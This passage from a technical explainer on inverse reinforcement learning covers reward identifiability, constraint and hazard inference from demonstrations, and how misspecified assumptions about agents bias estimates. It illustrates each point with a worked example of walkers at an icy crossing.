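g(s) + β × h(s′) − h(s),

so that h could absorb any potential shaping and leave g as the reward. This is how their disabled ant could learn to crawl, when the ant trained by the earlier method failed.

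They proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise the separation is only approximate. The crossing doesn't meet the second condition, because everybody who steps onto the ice has the same one-in-ten chance of falling. If x is the penalty for being on the ice and D is the penalty for having fallen, choices at the kerb show only that x + 0.1 × D is 5, so all four rows of the table remain possible.

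If rewards do depend on actions, changes in h can offset changes in g. Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues resolved this for readers of serialised fiction, who can quit after any episode. Lee and colleagues assumed that quitting is worth exactly zero, which fixes h and so determines the reward for reading on. They then used the estimated rewards to compare pricing plans. Their simulations favoured charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

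### Agents observed under several dynamics

More evidence can replace some of these assumptions. If the analyst records another 1,000 mornings after the council installs the handrail, the two logs together separate the harm of a fall from the dislike of ice. Before the handrail, the log odds put the cost of crossing at 5. If 16.8% of walkers take the detour afterwards, the log odds of −1.6 put the new cost at 1.4. The cost has fallen by 3.6 while p has fallen by 0.09, so D is 3.6/0.09 = 40, and the remaining cost of 1 is the minute of walking. If 55% had still taken the detour, the same arithmetic would give a D of 20 and a dislike of ice worth 2 minutes. (The walkers have to know how much the handrail helps, or a false belief will again look like a preference.)

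Cao and colleagues prove that two logs from agents with the same reward identify that reward up to a constant if the dynamics differ sufficiently. Two different discount factors can also be enough. The constant can never be determined, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently" into a test that a computer can run. Each log gives its own expression for the reward, and the two must agree:

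σ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − β₁ × Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = σ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − β₂ × Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′).

Each state and action gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the values V₁ and V₂ of every state. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, because the equations then leave only that constant undetermined. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a similar test applies, and it is easier to pass with fewer features.

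Passing the test in principle doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. With 1,000 mornings in each log and both values of p known, the 95% confidence interval for D is 40 ± 2.8. If the handrail had cut p only from 0.1 to 0.09, D would still be identified, but the interval would be 40 ± 25. Rolland and colleagues also warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics, and they derive a separate condition for that case.

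Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an *exogenous* variable, one that changes without regard to the agent's actions or the rest of the state, such as the weather at the crossing. Walkers may hate rain, but since neither route stops it, the analyst can't tell from their choices how much they hate it. This doesn't affect predictions of their route, as long as they still can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward compatible with two logs produces the best policy in a third environment, even if it isn't the agent's true reward.

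### Choosing which dynamics to observe

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proved that an experimenter who can set an environment's dynamics freely needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn all that can be learned about the reward. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

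*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extended this to finite numbers of demonstrations from agents who follow the logit rule. Its algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each further demonstration, it selects the dynamics that would add the most information, meaning those under which the agent's behaviour would respond most strongly to a small change in the reward.

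At the crossing, one morning's choice provides p² × π × (1 − π) of information about D, where π is the chance that a walker takes the detour. If D is about 40 and walkers care only about time and falls, the information is greatest when p is about 0.085. One morning at that p provides as much information as about 80 mornings at a p of 0.01. At a p of 0.5, a morning provides practically no information, because everybody takes the detour whether D is 40 or 50.

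Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst shortfall from optimal behaviour across the listed dynamics shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are listed. Dynamics outside the list have an additional error that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

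In tests on sets of 100 random mazes with three rewarded goals, letting the algorithm choose each maze from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Simulated experts in these mazes wandered at random, which showed that all the squares they could reach were equally rewarding.

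In a second experiment, Villin and colleagues trained the algorithm on ten randomly generated environments and tested the result on 1,000 new ones. When the ten differed from each other to varying degrees, the worst shortfall was 0.126 with active choice, 0.196 with cycling and 0.244 with learning from a single environment. When they were all about equally different, active choice was only slightly better than cycling (0.029 against 0.032). In both cases, results were slightly better without the first phase, although the proof requires it. The experts in these tests followed the logit rule with a noise scale that the algorithm was given, so the gains may be smaller with people.

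### Carrying a reward to new dynamics

Often, nobody has demonstrated any behaviour in the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a reward there once the analyst has fixed an anchor. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the old log and then plan with it under the new dynamics, but any error in the estimate carries into the plan. The paper's alternative solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of a poor fit to the old environment's equations. Errors in the old dynamics still carry over.

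Hao and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations, using no treatment as the anchor. With 2,500 episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, joint estimation cut the average squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment policies hardly improved, and their average loss relative to the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Joint estimation therefore matters mainly to someone who needs to know how good an outcome to expect. Hao and colleagues take the anchor as given, and neither approach protects against a wrong one.

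### Predictions that don't need the true reward

Some counterfactual predictions are the same for every reward that fits the log. If roadworks lengthen the detour to 4 minutes, all four rows of the handrail table predict that 73.1% of walkers will take it, and so does log π. The roadworks add a known amount to one reward without changing the dynamics, so the shaping terms still cancel.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons between policies. Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between two policies is identified as long as the dynamics and discount factor do not change. An analyst can calculate it with log π in place of the unknown reward. The same holds for predicting what agents will do after losing some of their options.

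If the council fences off the ice instead of installing a handrail, the soft value of standing at the kerb falls from −2.87 to −3, as calculated earlier. With log π as the reward, it falls from 0 to −0.13, the same loss. The recorded choices therefore determine the effect of the fence but not of the handrail, because only the handrail changes the dynamics.

### Confidence intervals

To calculate such differences in larger problems, an analyst must estimate π and the state values, often with neural networks or other flexible methods. These methods smooth their estimates, which introduces a bias that ordinary standard errors do not account for. *Debiased inference* uses the log to estimate this bias and subtract it.

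For the fence, the target is log π(detour), and the debiased estimate is

log π̂(detour) + (recorded share of detours)/π̂(detour) − 1,

where π̂ is the fitted probability. Suppose smoothing has produced a π̂ of 0.85, when the recorded share is 0.881. The uncorrected answer is −0.163. The correction is 0.881/0.85 − 1 = 0.036, which gives −0.126, very close to the exact −0.127. With 1,000 mornings, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.023.

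When agents make a sequence of decisions, the estimated values need a correction too. For each row of the log, the method compares the estimated value of the action with log π̂ plus the discounted value of the state that followed. It weights the difference by how much more often the new policy would reach that state and action than the recorded agents did. Van der Laan and colleagues fit the estimates on some agents' histories and calculate the corrections on others'. The remaining error depends on products and squares of the original errors, so it becomes negligible in large samples if the original estimates are reasonably good. The theory also requires every action to have some minimum probability, because the weights become extremely large for actions that agents almost never take.

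In simulations with 10,000 histories, the corrections reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for agents adapting to fewer options. Across all sample sizes, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90–97% of the time.

Van der Laan and colleagues then reanalysed two economic studies. One used a 1987 survey of employed Americans, who decided on each day of an illness whether to work and whether to see a doctor. With a β of 0.95, barring visits in the first three days would reduce the expected discounted number of visits per illness by 0.225 (95% interval 0.197 to 0.253). The other study followed 2,104 couples choosing between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilisation. Removing sterilisation would change expected discounted births by only −0.004 (interval −0.019 to 0.011), because most affected couples would switch to temporary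 methods.

The intervals cover only sampling error and assume that the logit rule, the discount factor and rational expectations are correct. Barring early doctor's visits appears to raise patients' average reward by 0.379, but this figure leaves out the taste shocks. If those shocks reflect good unrecorded reasons for seeing a doctor, losing the option can't have made patients better off. The fence at the crossing likewise raises the average reward even of walkers it harms.

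In the illness study, the estimated rewards are also much less certain than the predictions. To estimate rewards, van der Laan and colleagues had to assume that working through an illness without seeing a doctor is worth zero. Under that assumption, the estimated reward for staying at home without a visit on the first day rises from 0.18 to 0.86 as the assumed β goes from 0.90 to 0.99, while the predicted fall in visits stays between 0.22 and 0.24.

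## Inferring hazards from what agents avoid

Several methods try to infer *constraints* from what agents avoid. A constraint is a rule that forbids certain states or actions whatever reward they would bring. For example, an engineer who builds a robot guide may need only constraints on where it can lead walkers, without knowing how much they mind falling.

People make such inferences from infancy. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which infants see an agent jump behind a screen on its way to a goal and infer that the screen hides an obstacle. The paper turns this and similar experiments into a test for machines. A program with built-in planning and physics handled new scenes better than a neural network that had to learn both from examples.

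The infants assume that agents take the most efficient route they can, so a jump must have a reason. Methods for inferring hazards rely on the avoidance assumption, which has four parts:

| Part of the assumption | How it could fail at the icy crossing |
|---|---|
| Agents know about the hazard | Fresh snow covers the ice |
| They dislike it | Some walkers enjoy sliding |
| They can avoid it | Roadworks have closed the detour |
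| They would otherwise have gone there | The shops are all on the near side |

If walkers don't know about the ice, don't mind it or have no other route, they cross, and an analyst who trusts the assumption concludes that the ice is safe. If they have no reason to cross, they stay away even when the road is dry, and an analyst who overlooks this will mistake a harmless road for a hazard.

### Why the task reward matters

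To tell whether agents would have gone somewhere if it were safe, an analyst needs to know what they were trying to do. Suppose a path round a frozen pond takes 2 minutes and a shortcut over the ice takes 1. With a noise scale of 1 minute and no hazard, 73.1% of walkers would be expected to take the shortcut under the logit rule, but all 20 walkers in the log went round.

Under the unconstrained model, each of the 20 detours round the ice has a probability of 0.269, so the log-likelihood is 20 × ln 0.269, or −26.3. If a rule forbids crossing the ice, going round is the only option, so each detour has a probability of 1 and the log-likelihood is 0. Adding the rule therefore makes the recorded detours about 250 billion times more probable.

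In general, if the unconstrained model expects a share q of agents to use a place and N out of N avoid it, forbidding the place raises the log-likelihood by

−N × log(1 − q).

The table applies this to 20 walkers and varies how much time the ice would save them.

| Effect of the shortcut on walking time | Expected share who use it (q) | Rise in log-likelihood if it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 2 minutes | 88.1% | 42.5 |
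| Saves 1 minute | 73.1% | 26.3 |
| Makes no difference | 50% | 13.9 |
| Adds 2 minutes | 11.9% | 2.5 |
| Adds 5 minutes | 0.7% | 0.1 |

The walkers behave identically in every row, so the strength of the evidence depends entirely on q, which comes from the task reward. An analyst who thinks the ice saves a minute when it really adds five will find overwhelming evidence for a rule that may not exist.

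### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this reasoning to whole routes. They take the task reward as given and use the whole-history version of maximum entropy. The probability of a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) is then

exp(R(ξ))/Z(C)

if the set of constraints C allows it, and zero otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the allowed routes. Since the rewards of the recorded routes are fixed, the only way to raise the likelihood is to make Z(C) smaller by forbidding other routes. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible from the unconstrained model without forbidding any route in the log.

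Taken literally, this leads to forbidding everything that nobody did, because an extra rule against an unrecorded action never lowers the likelihood. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the method with a penalty on the number of constraints. Scobee and Sastry's own algorithm adds rules one at a time:

1. For each state, action or feature that appears in no recorded route, calculate the share of routes in the current model that would include it.
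2. Forbid the one with the largest share.
3. Stop when the next rule would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

For the pond, forbidding the ice improves the log-likelihood by 1.31 per walker. If the model then predicts that 2% of walkers will cut across a lawn and none do, forbidding the lawn adds only 0.02 per walker. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main examples, which would accept the rule about the ice and reject the one about the lawn. They also prove that two rules chosen greedily cover at least 75% of the probability that the best pair could cover, and that the guarantee is at least 63% for any number of rules.

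In a test on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the goal would rarely have made that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry used ordinary IRL to estimate the task reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. This is a good way to satisfy the fourth part of the assumption, because the earlier walks show where people would otherwise have gone. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, though the squares it did mark made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that were clear.

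### One crossing rules out a ban

Suppose a twenty-first walker goes straight across the pond. A rule that forbids the ice then gives the whole log a probability of zero, however many people went round. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

A finite penalty fits the data better. The odds of avoiding the ice are 20 to 1, which gives log odds of 3.0. Crossing the ice also saves a minute, so the walkers act as if stepping onto it were as bad as losing 4 minutes. With this penalty the log-likelihood is −4.0, compared with −26.6 for a model without a hazard. The twenty-first walker may have made a mistake or had a good reason to hurry, but either way, the log is still strong evidence that people dislike the ice.

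A ban on crossing the pond is an infinite penalty, which fits a log best whenever nobody in it crosses. But a ban can't account for a change in beliefs. If the 20 walkers learn from a trusted sign that the pond has frozen solid, some of them may start to cross, but a model with a ban still predicts that none will.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood and replaces the list of forbidden states with a learned function that gives each step a probability of being allowed. The probability that a whole route is allowed is the product over its steps. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object that this can make a robot much too cautious, because one step with a low probability gives the whole route a low probability. Even a route of 100 steps that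 are each 99% likely to be allowed has only a 37% probability of being allowed.

### Learning one constraint from several tasks

People avoid breaking plates both when making toast and when washing up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues use examples like this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) to argue that demonstrations of different tasks can reveal the safety rules the tasks share. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already proposed a method for learning a constraint shared across tasks, with a guarantee that the learned constraint never forbids more than the true one.

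Kim and colleagues set up a game between a *policy player* and a *constraint player*, which are two optimisation routines with opposing aims. Let c(s, a) be the cost that a candidate constraint assigns to a step, and let J(π, c) be the expected total of these costs under policy π. The game runs as follows:

1. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward for each task, with no constraint at first.
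2. The constraint player finds the c that maximises the sum over tasks of J(learner's policy, c) − J(expert's policy, c). This puts high costs on steps that the learner takes and the experts don't.
3. The policy player finds the best policy for each task again, this time keeping the total cost within a limit that the experts also meet.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the constraint player can no longer tell the learner from the experts.

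With only one task, the game can again forbid too much. Suppose the log covers only people walking past the pond to a shop, and a lawn lies out of their way. A learner that behaves partly at random, as the usual entropy bonus encourages, will sometimes wander onto the lawn. The constraint player can then penalise the learner but not the experts by forbidding the lawn. Adding a log of people who cross the lawn to reach a school prevents this, because the rule would penalise those experts too. Nobody crosses the pond in either log, so the rule against the ice remains.

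Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks. The robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty for every step inside one. A network trained on one task put walls in the wrong places, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network for each task and combining the results also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks roughly recovered the maze.

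With enough rounds, the game provably produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. This holds even if the learned constraint is wrong. The true constraint is one of the candidates, so if the learner broke it much more often than the expert, the constraint player could use it to tell the two apart.

This guarantee covers only the recorded tasks. Kim and colleagues' theorem for identifying the constraint everywhere, which would guarantee safety on any task, requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must give up some reward because of the constraint, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. For a problem the size of Rust's bus model, with 90 states and two actions, that would mean 180 tasks. Good average performance on new tasks from the same distribution requires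 far fewer recorded tasks, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

A list of forbidden states can't express rules about the order of events. For example, a robot pushing a peg into a shallow hole has to keep the peg in contact with the hole while inserting it. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) adapts the game to such rules. Its constraint player is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates logical formulas containing words such as "until" and "always". The rule it learned for the peg task also worked on a real robot with a tilted hole, which the demonstrations hadn't included. The algorithm scores a formula zero if even one expert demonstration breaks it, so it is as sensitive to a single lapse as Scobee and Sastry's method.

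### States from which failure is inevitable

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, even with perfect demonstrations and unlimited data, the game recovers every state from which the agent can no longer escape the hazard, rather than the hazard itself. Control engineers call this set of states the *backward reachable tube*.

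Let F be the set of failure states, such as a car touching a wall. Let B be the set of states from which the agent will end up in F whatever it does, allowing for the worst possible disturbance. B includes F, because an agent that has already failed can't avoid failing. The proof has four steps:

1. An expert who never enters F never enters B either, because every path from B leads to F. Conversely, an expert who never enters B never enters F, because F is part of B. The instructions "avoid F" and "avoid B" therefore allow exactly the same policies, and no record of safe behaviour can show which of them the expert was following.
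2. In the first round of the game, the learner has no constraint. Because of the entropy bonus, it visits every state with some probability above zero, including those in B.
3. The expert never visits B but, thanks to the same bonus, visits every state outside B with some probability above zero.
4. The best way to tell the learner's states from the expert's is to score each state by log(learner's frequency/expert's frequency). In B the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite. Outside B, both frequencies are above zero and the score is finite. The states with an infinite score, which the method forbids, are therefore exactly B.

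Suppose a car approaches a wall at 8 m/s and has no room to swerve. A car with speed v that brakes at a rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which is 64/8 = 8 metres if the brakes can manage 4 m/s². A careful driver is never closer than 8 metres to the wall at this speed, so the method forbids the last 8 metres, although the only failure is touching the wall. If the brakes can manage 8 m/s², the car stops in 4 metres, and only the last 4 metres should be forbidden.

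A constraint learned from one car may be wrong for another. If an engineer applies a rule learned from a car with weak brakes to a car with stronger ones, the second car will start braking 8 metres from the wall when it could safely wait until 4.

In the other direction, where the car with weaker brakes uses the rule learned from the better-braked car, the result depends on how it uses the rule. A planner that looks ahead with an accurate model of the weaker brakes will start braking 8 metres from the wall. But a controller that only checks whether the car is in a forbidden state now will let it continue at 8 m/s until it is 4 metres away, and it will hit the wall at about 5.7 m/s. Qadri and colleagues also warn that a rule learned on a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious. The logic of their first step suggests otherwise for a planner that looks ahead. The weaker-braked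 car would crash from every state forbidden for the better-braked car anyway, so avoiding those states doesn't rule out any safe path.

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on two simulated cars, one more agile than the other, steering around a circular obstacle with about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned constraints resembled the inevitable-failure sets they had computed directly, and the less agile car had the larger set. The agile car's set nearly matched the obstacle itself. They suggest this is why other researchers, who mostly tested agile systems, believed they were recovering the true constraint.

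To get closer to the real hazard, they propose learning a constraint for each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. The two cars would give forbidden zones of 8 metres and 4 metres from the wall, so only the 4-metre zone would remain, and adding cars with better brakes would shrink it further. As with the logs from before and after the handrail, comparing behaviour under different dynamics separates quantities that a single log combines.

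The larger set is more useful for some purposes, such as training a *safety filter*. A safety filter changes a robot controller's commands as little as possible to prevent an accident, so it has to intervene while the accident is still avoidable. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, trained such filters on labels from a learned constraint. In four simulations, including a car, a pendulum and a quadrotor, their filters outperformed two earlier methods and did about as well as filters trained on the true labels.

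Yang and Sibai point out that the learned set becomes too large if the expert departs from the assumed task for reasons other than safety. A driver who brakes no harder than 2 m/s² to keep passengers comfortable starts braking 16 metres from the wall. If the task reward leaves out comfort, the method will forbid all 16 metres, even for a car that could stop in 4.

### Learning constraints without unsafe data

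Many of these methods repeatedly try out policies while they learn. A policy that drives into a wall does no damage in a simulator, but a real robot can't learn this way. Some offline methods avoid these trials but still need recordings of behaviour that may have been unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations and a known task reward.

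*CF-KKT* first learns the dynamics from the demonstrations. It then takes short stretches of an expert's behaviour, changes the actions slightly and uses the learned dynamics to predict what would have happened. If the predicted reward, including the reward expected afterwards, is higher than for the original, the method treats the altered version as forbidden. This relies on the assumption that the expert did as well as the rules allow, so any version that does better must break a rule.

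Demonstrations also provide evidence of constraints. Under the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, anything the agent would gain by going further than its best allowed action must be balanced by a constraint that stops it. A walker who follows the edge of a pond would save time by moving inwards, so a constraint probably begins at the edge. A walker in the middle of a wide path who would gain nothing by moving left or right provides no such evidence.

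When the form of the rule is known, inferring it from these conditions may take very little data. Zhang and colleagues estimated a position limit of −2.98 from a single demonstration of a simulated running robot, when the true limit was −3. The same approach did worse on a four-legged robot, estimating −2.05 instead of −3.

For rules of unknown shape, CF-KKT outperformed ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. Across four simulated mazes, CF-KKT's accuracy averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE's 0.43, where accuracy is the area that both the learned and the true forbidden regions cover, divided by the area that either covers. On five robot control tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 35% and 97% compared with ICSDICE. A four-legged robot using the constraint CF-KKT learned still broke the true constraint on about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from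 82.

The argument about altered actions holds only if the expert found the best allowed behaviour. If the expert missed a better route, the method will wrongly infer that a rule forbids it. The dynamics model must also be accurate for behaviour outside the demonstrations. At the pond, a model learned only from people who went round has no data on falls. It may predict a quick, safe crossing, and the method will correctly infer that something forbids the ice. But if a fence makes the crossing impossible, the same model may still predict that people could walk through, and the method will mistake a physical barrier for a rule.

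*SafeQIL*, an algorithm by Papadopoulos and Vouros, estimates how much each state resembles those in the demonstrations instead of trying to recover a constraint. It penalises unfamiliar states and limits their estimated value, so that a high task reward can't easily lead the robot into them. The demonstrations are all safe, but the algorithm also learns by trial and error, so it can break the rules during training.

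Papadopoulos and Vouros gave each method 40 human demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks. SafeQIL reduced the cost of safety violations by 30% to 92% compared with a standard algorithm that ignored safety. The smallest reduction was on a navigation task, where the cost fell from 49 to 34 and the reward fell from 27 to 5. The human demonstrators had a cost of 0 and a reward of 11. Two earlier constraint-learning methods had costs of about 63 on this task, higher than the standard algorithm's 49, though one of them did better with other settings. Safe demonstrations therefore don't guarantee a safe robot, even with a method designed to learn constraints from them.

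### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

An analyst may be able to infer preferences without a record of behaviour. Suppose someone switches on a household robot in a room where Alice has lived for some time, and an unbroken vase stands in the middle of the floor. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that the intact vase is evidence of what Alice wants, because she would probably have knocked it over by now if she hadn't cared about it.

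We can calculate the strength of this evidence as we did for the pond. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it with probability 0.731 on each trip across the room, because the direct route goes through it. The vase would survive one trip with probability 0.269, and five trips with probability 0.269⁵, or about 0.0014. Suppose also that Alice would always go round a vase she cared about. Then the vase is about 700 times as likely to survive five trips if she cares about it as if she doesn't.

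The full algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, works with a single observed state:

1. Start with a guess at the weights of Alice's reward, and calculate her policy by the logit rule.
2. Consider every history of a given length that could have ended in the observed state, and calculate how probable each one is.
3. For each history, calculate the change in the weights that would make it more likely, as in ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL.
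4. Average these changes, giving more weight to more probable histories, adjust the reward accordingly and repeat.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. They asked the robot to go to a door and didn't mention the vase. It inferred that broken vases were bad and went round the vase. It could also infer tasks nobody had mentioned. After seeing two apples in a basket near some apple trees, it picked more apples.

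In another test, the robot saw a toy train still running and one of two batteries gone. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and used the remaining battery to keep it going. Two simpler methods, which discourage the robot from changing its surroundings, also protected the vase but treated using the battery as damage. However, the algorithm couldn't distinguish between Alice wanting a running train and just disliking batteries, since either would explain what the robot saw.

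The method failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route. Someone who didn't care about vases would have left this one alone too, so its survival was almost no evidence of Alice's preferences. The robot's route went through the vase, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase when Shah and colleagues gave it less precise information about Alice, telling it to treat all her possible starting positions as equally likely, because from some of them she would have had a reason to pass that way.

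The inference also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, almost any reward could explain the room. If it assumes too long a time, it still tends to infer correctly what to avoid, because the longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it gets worse at inferring tasks. For example, if Alice picked two apples in a few steps and the robot assumes she had 100, it may infer that she doesn't much care for apples.

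Shah and colleagues gave the robot the true dynamics and a hand-written list of relevant features, and they describe both as unrealistic. Without the dynamics, a robot can't tell what people did from what would have happened anyway. A robot that didn't know snow melts might conclude that somebody had cleared it from the garden. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving everything as it is, which conflicts with almost any new task. Shah and colleagues handled this by adding the inferred reward to the new task's reward, with a weight they tuned for each method.

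Some preferences leave no trace of this kind. People need oxygen, but nobody put it in the air for them. The air in the room would be the same whatever Alice wanted, so the algorithm would infer that she has no preference about it.

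## When agents do not avoid what is bad for them

When the avoidance assumption fails, an analyst can badly misjudge how much agents mind a harm. We can calculate the errors for the icy crossing, where the true p is 0.1 and the true D is 40. The analyst knows p, assumes the walkers know it too, and fits D by the logit rule with σ = 1, so the estimate of D is 10 × (log odds of a detour + 2). In the table, we change one fact about the walkers or their situation at a time.

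| What is different | Share taking the detour | Estimated D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 40 |
| Half the walkers don't know about the ice | 50% | 20 |
| None of them know | 11.9% | 0 |
| All of them know, but their σ is 2 | 73.1% | 30 |
| They follow habits from before the ice formed | 43.4% | 17 |
| They count only half the harm, because it comes later | 50% | 20 |
| Roadworks close the detour on half the mornings | 44.0% | 18 |
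| They value a fall at +40 | 0.25% | −40 |
| The harm falls on somebody else, and they ignore it | 11.9% | 0 |

All these failures lower the estimate, whereas the estimate rises when walkers overestimate a risk. Four of the causes give estimates between 17 and 20, so we can't identify the cause from the number alone, though we can sometimes identify it from other patterns in the log.

### Ignorance

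Walkers who don't know about the ice expect to save two minutes at no risk, and 88.1% of them cross. If only one walker in ten is unaware of the ice, the estimate of D falls from 40 to 34. The error is much larger for worse hazards. If a fall is so bad that informed walkers never cross, the unaware walkers who cross still make up 8.8% of all walkers, so the estimate cannot rise above 43 however bad a fall is.

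An analyst can detect ignorance if the log follows the same people over time. When half the walkers are ignorant, a model that treats all walkers as alike predicts that 66% of walkers will take the detour on four, five or six mornings out of ten. Only 2% do, because informed walkers nearly always take the detour and ignorant ones nearly always cross. Ignorant walkers may also switch to the detour after a fall, whereas those who already knew the risk have no reason to change. A log with one morning per walker contains neither pattern. An analyst with such a log would expect a warning sign to have no effect, but it would raise the share of detours from 50% to 88.1%.

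In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the analyst assumes the person knew the opening hours, the best explanation is that they wanted a walk.

Agents may also know something that the log leaves out. Suppose the ice forms on only half the mornings, and walkers can see it but nobody records it. They mostly cross on dry mornings and take the detour on icy ones, so half their choices are detours and only 1.2% of crossings end in a fall. An analyst who estimates p from those falls gets 0.012, which gives a D of 168, more than four times the real value. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such gaps in medical records can make good decisions look like poor ones. Their method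 searches for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal.

### Carelessness and habit

Careless walkers with a σ of 2 cross more than twice as often as careful ones, which lowers the estimate of D to 30. They also respond less to changes in walking time. If roadworks lengthen the detour by a minute, the share who take it falls from 73.1% to 62.2%, while the analyst expects it to fall to 50%. With data from before and after the roadworks, the analyst could estimate σ instead of assuming it.

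Carelessness can also mean overlooking the hazard. If every walker fails to notice the ice on half the mornings, the share of detours is 50%, the same as when half the walkers are ignorant of the hazard, but the walkers do not fall into two groups. When there are several hazards, selective attention may be easier to detect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver who paid different amounts of attention to ice, traffic cones and parked cars. It then fitted the rewards, noise scale, rate of random choices and discount factor together. Even the best combination failed to capture the driver's behaviour, although the scenario was chosen to demonstrate this.

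An agent acting from habit can repeat a choice after the reasons for it have changed. Suppose walkers reconsider their route on only one morning in ten and otherwise repeat yesterday's choice. When the ice first forms, most of them still cross, and over the next ten mornings only 43.4% of choices are detours. In the long run the share of detours settles at 88.1% and the estimate of D is correct. The analyst will still overstate the estimate's precision, because 1,000 mornings contain only about 100 decisions.

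Once habits have settled, a walker who crossed the ice yesterday has a 91% chance of crossing today, compared with 1.2% for one who took the detour. The analyst's model predicts 11.9% for both. Walkers who don't know the ice is dangerous also repeat their choices, but closing the route across it for a week can distinguish habit from ignorance. When the route reopens, most habitual walkers will stay on the detour, while those unaware of the danger will go back to the ice.

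### Short-sightedness

If the worst effect of a fall is a stiff hip weeks later, walkers who give later harm half its proper weight behave as if D were 20. The log of one crossing does not distinguish them from people who mind falling half as much, but a comparison with their behaviour around hazards that hurt immediately might.

Delays make the problem worse. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future by the same factor for each day of delay. Skalse and Abate note that many behavioural studies suggest people instead discount hyperbolically, giving special weight to the immediate present.

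Steinhardt and Evans simulated the effect with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. The reward for finishing shrinks slightly each day, so a rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or not at all. The simulated Alice puts it off until the last day. After she has waited six days, a model that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to the paper not being worth the work to her. When she finishes it on the ninth day, the model attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

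### Missing alternatives

If roadworks close the detour on half the mornings and the analyst doesn't know, the estimate of D falls to 18. The analyst may be able to detect the closure from the dates, since some mornings would have no detours. If the detour is always closed, there is no finite estimate, because a lower D always fits slightly better.

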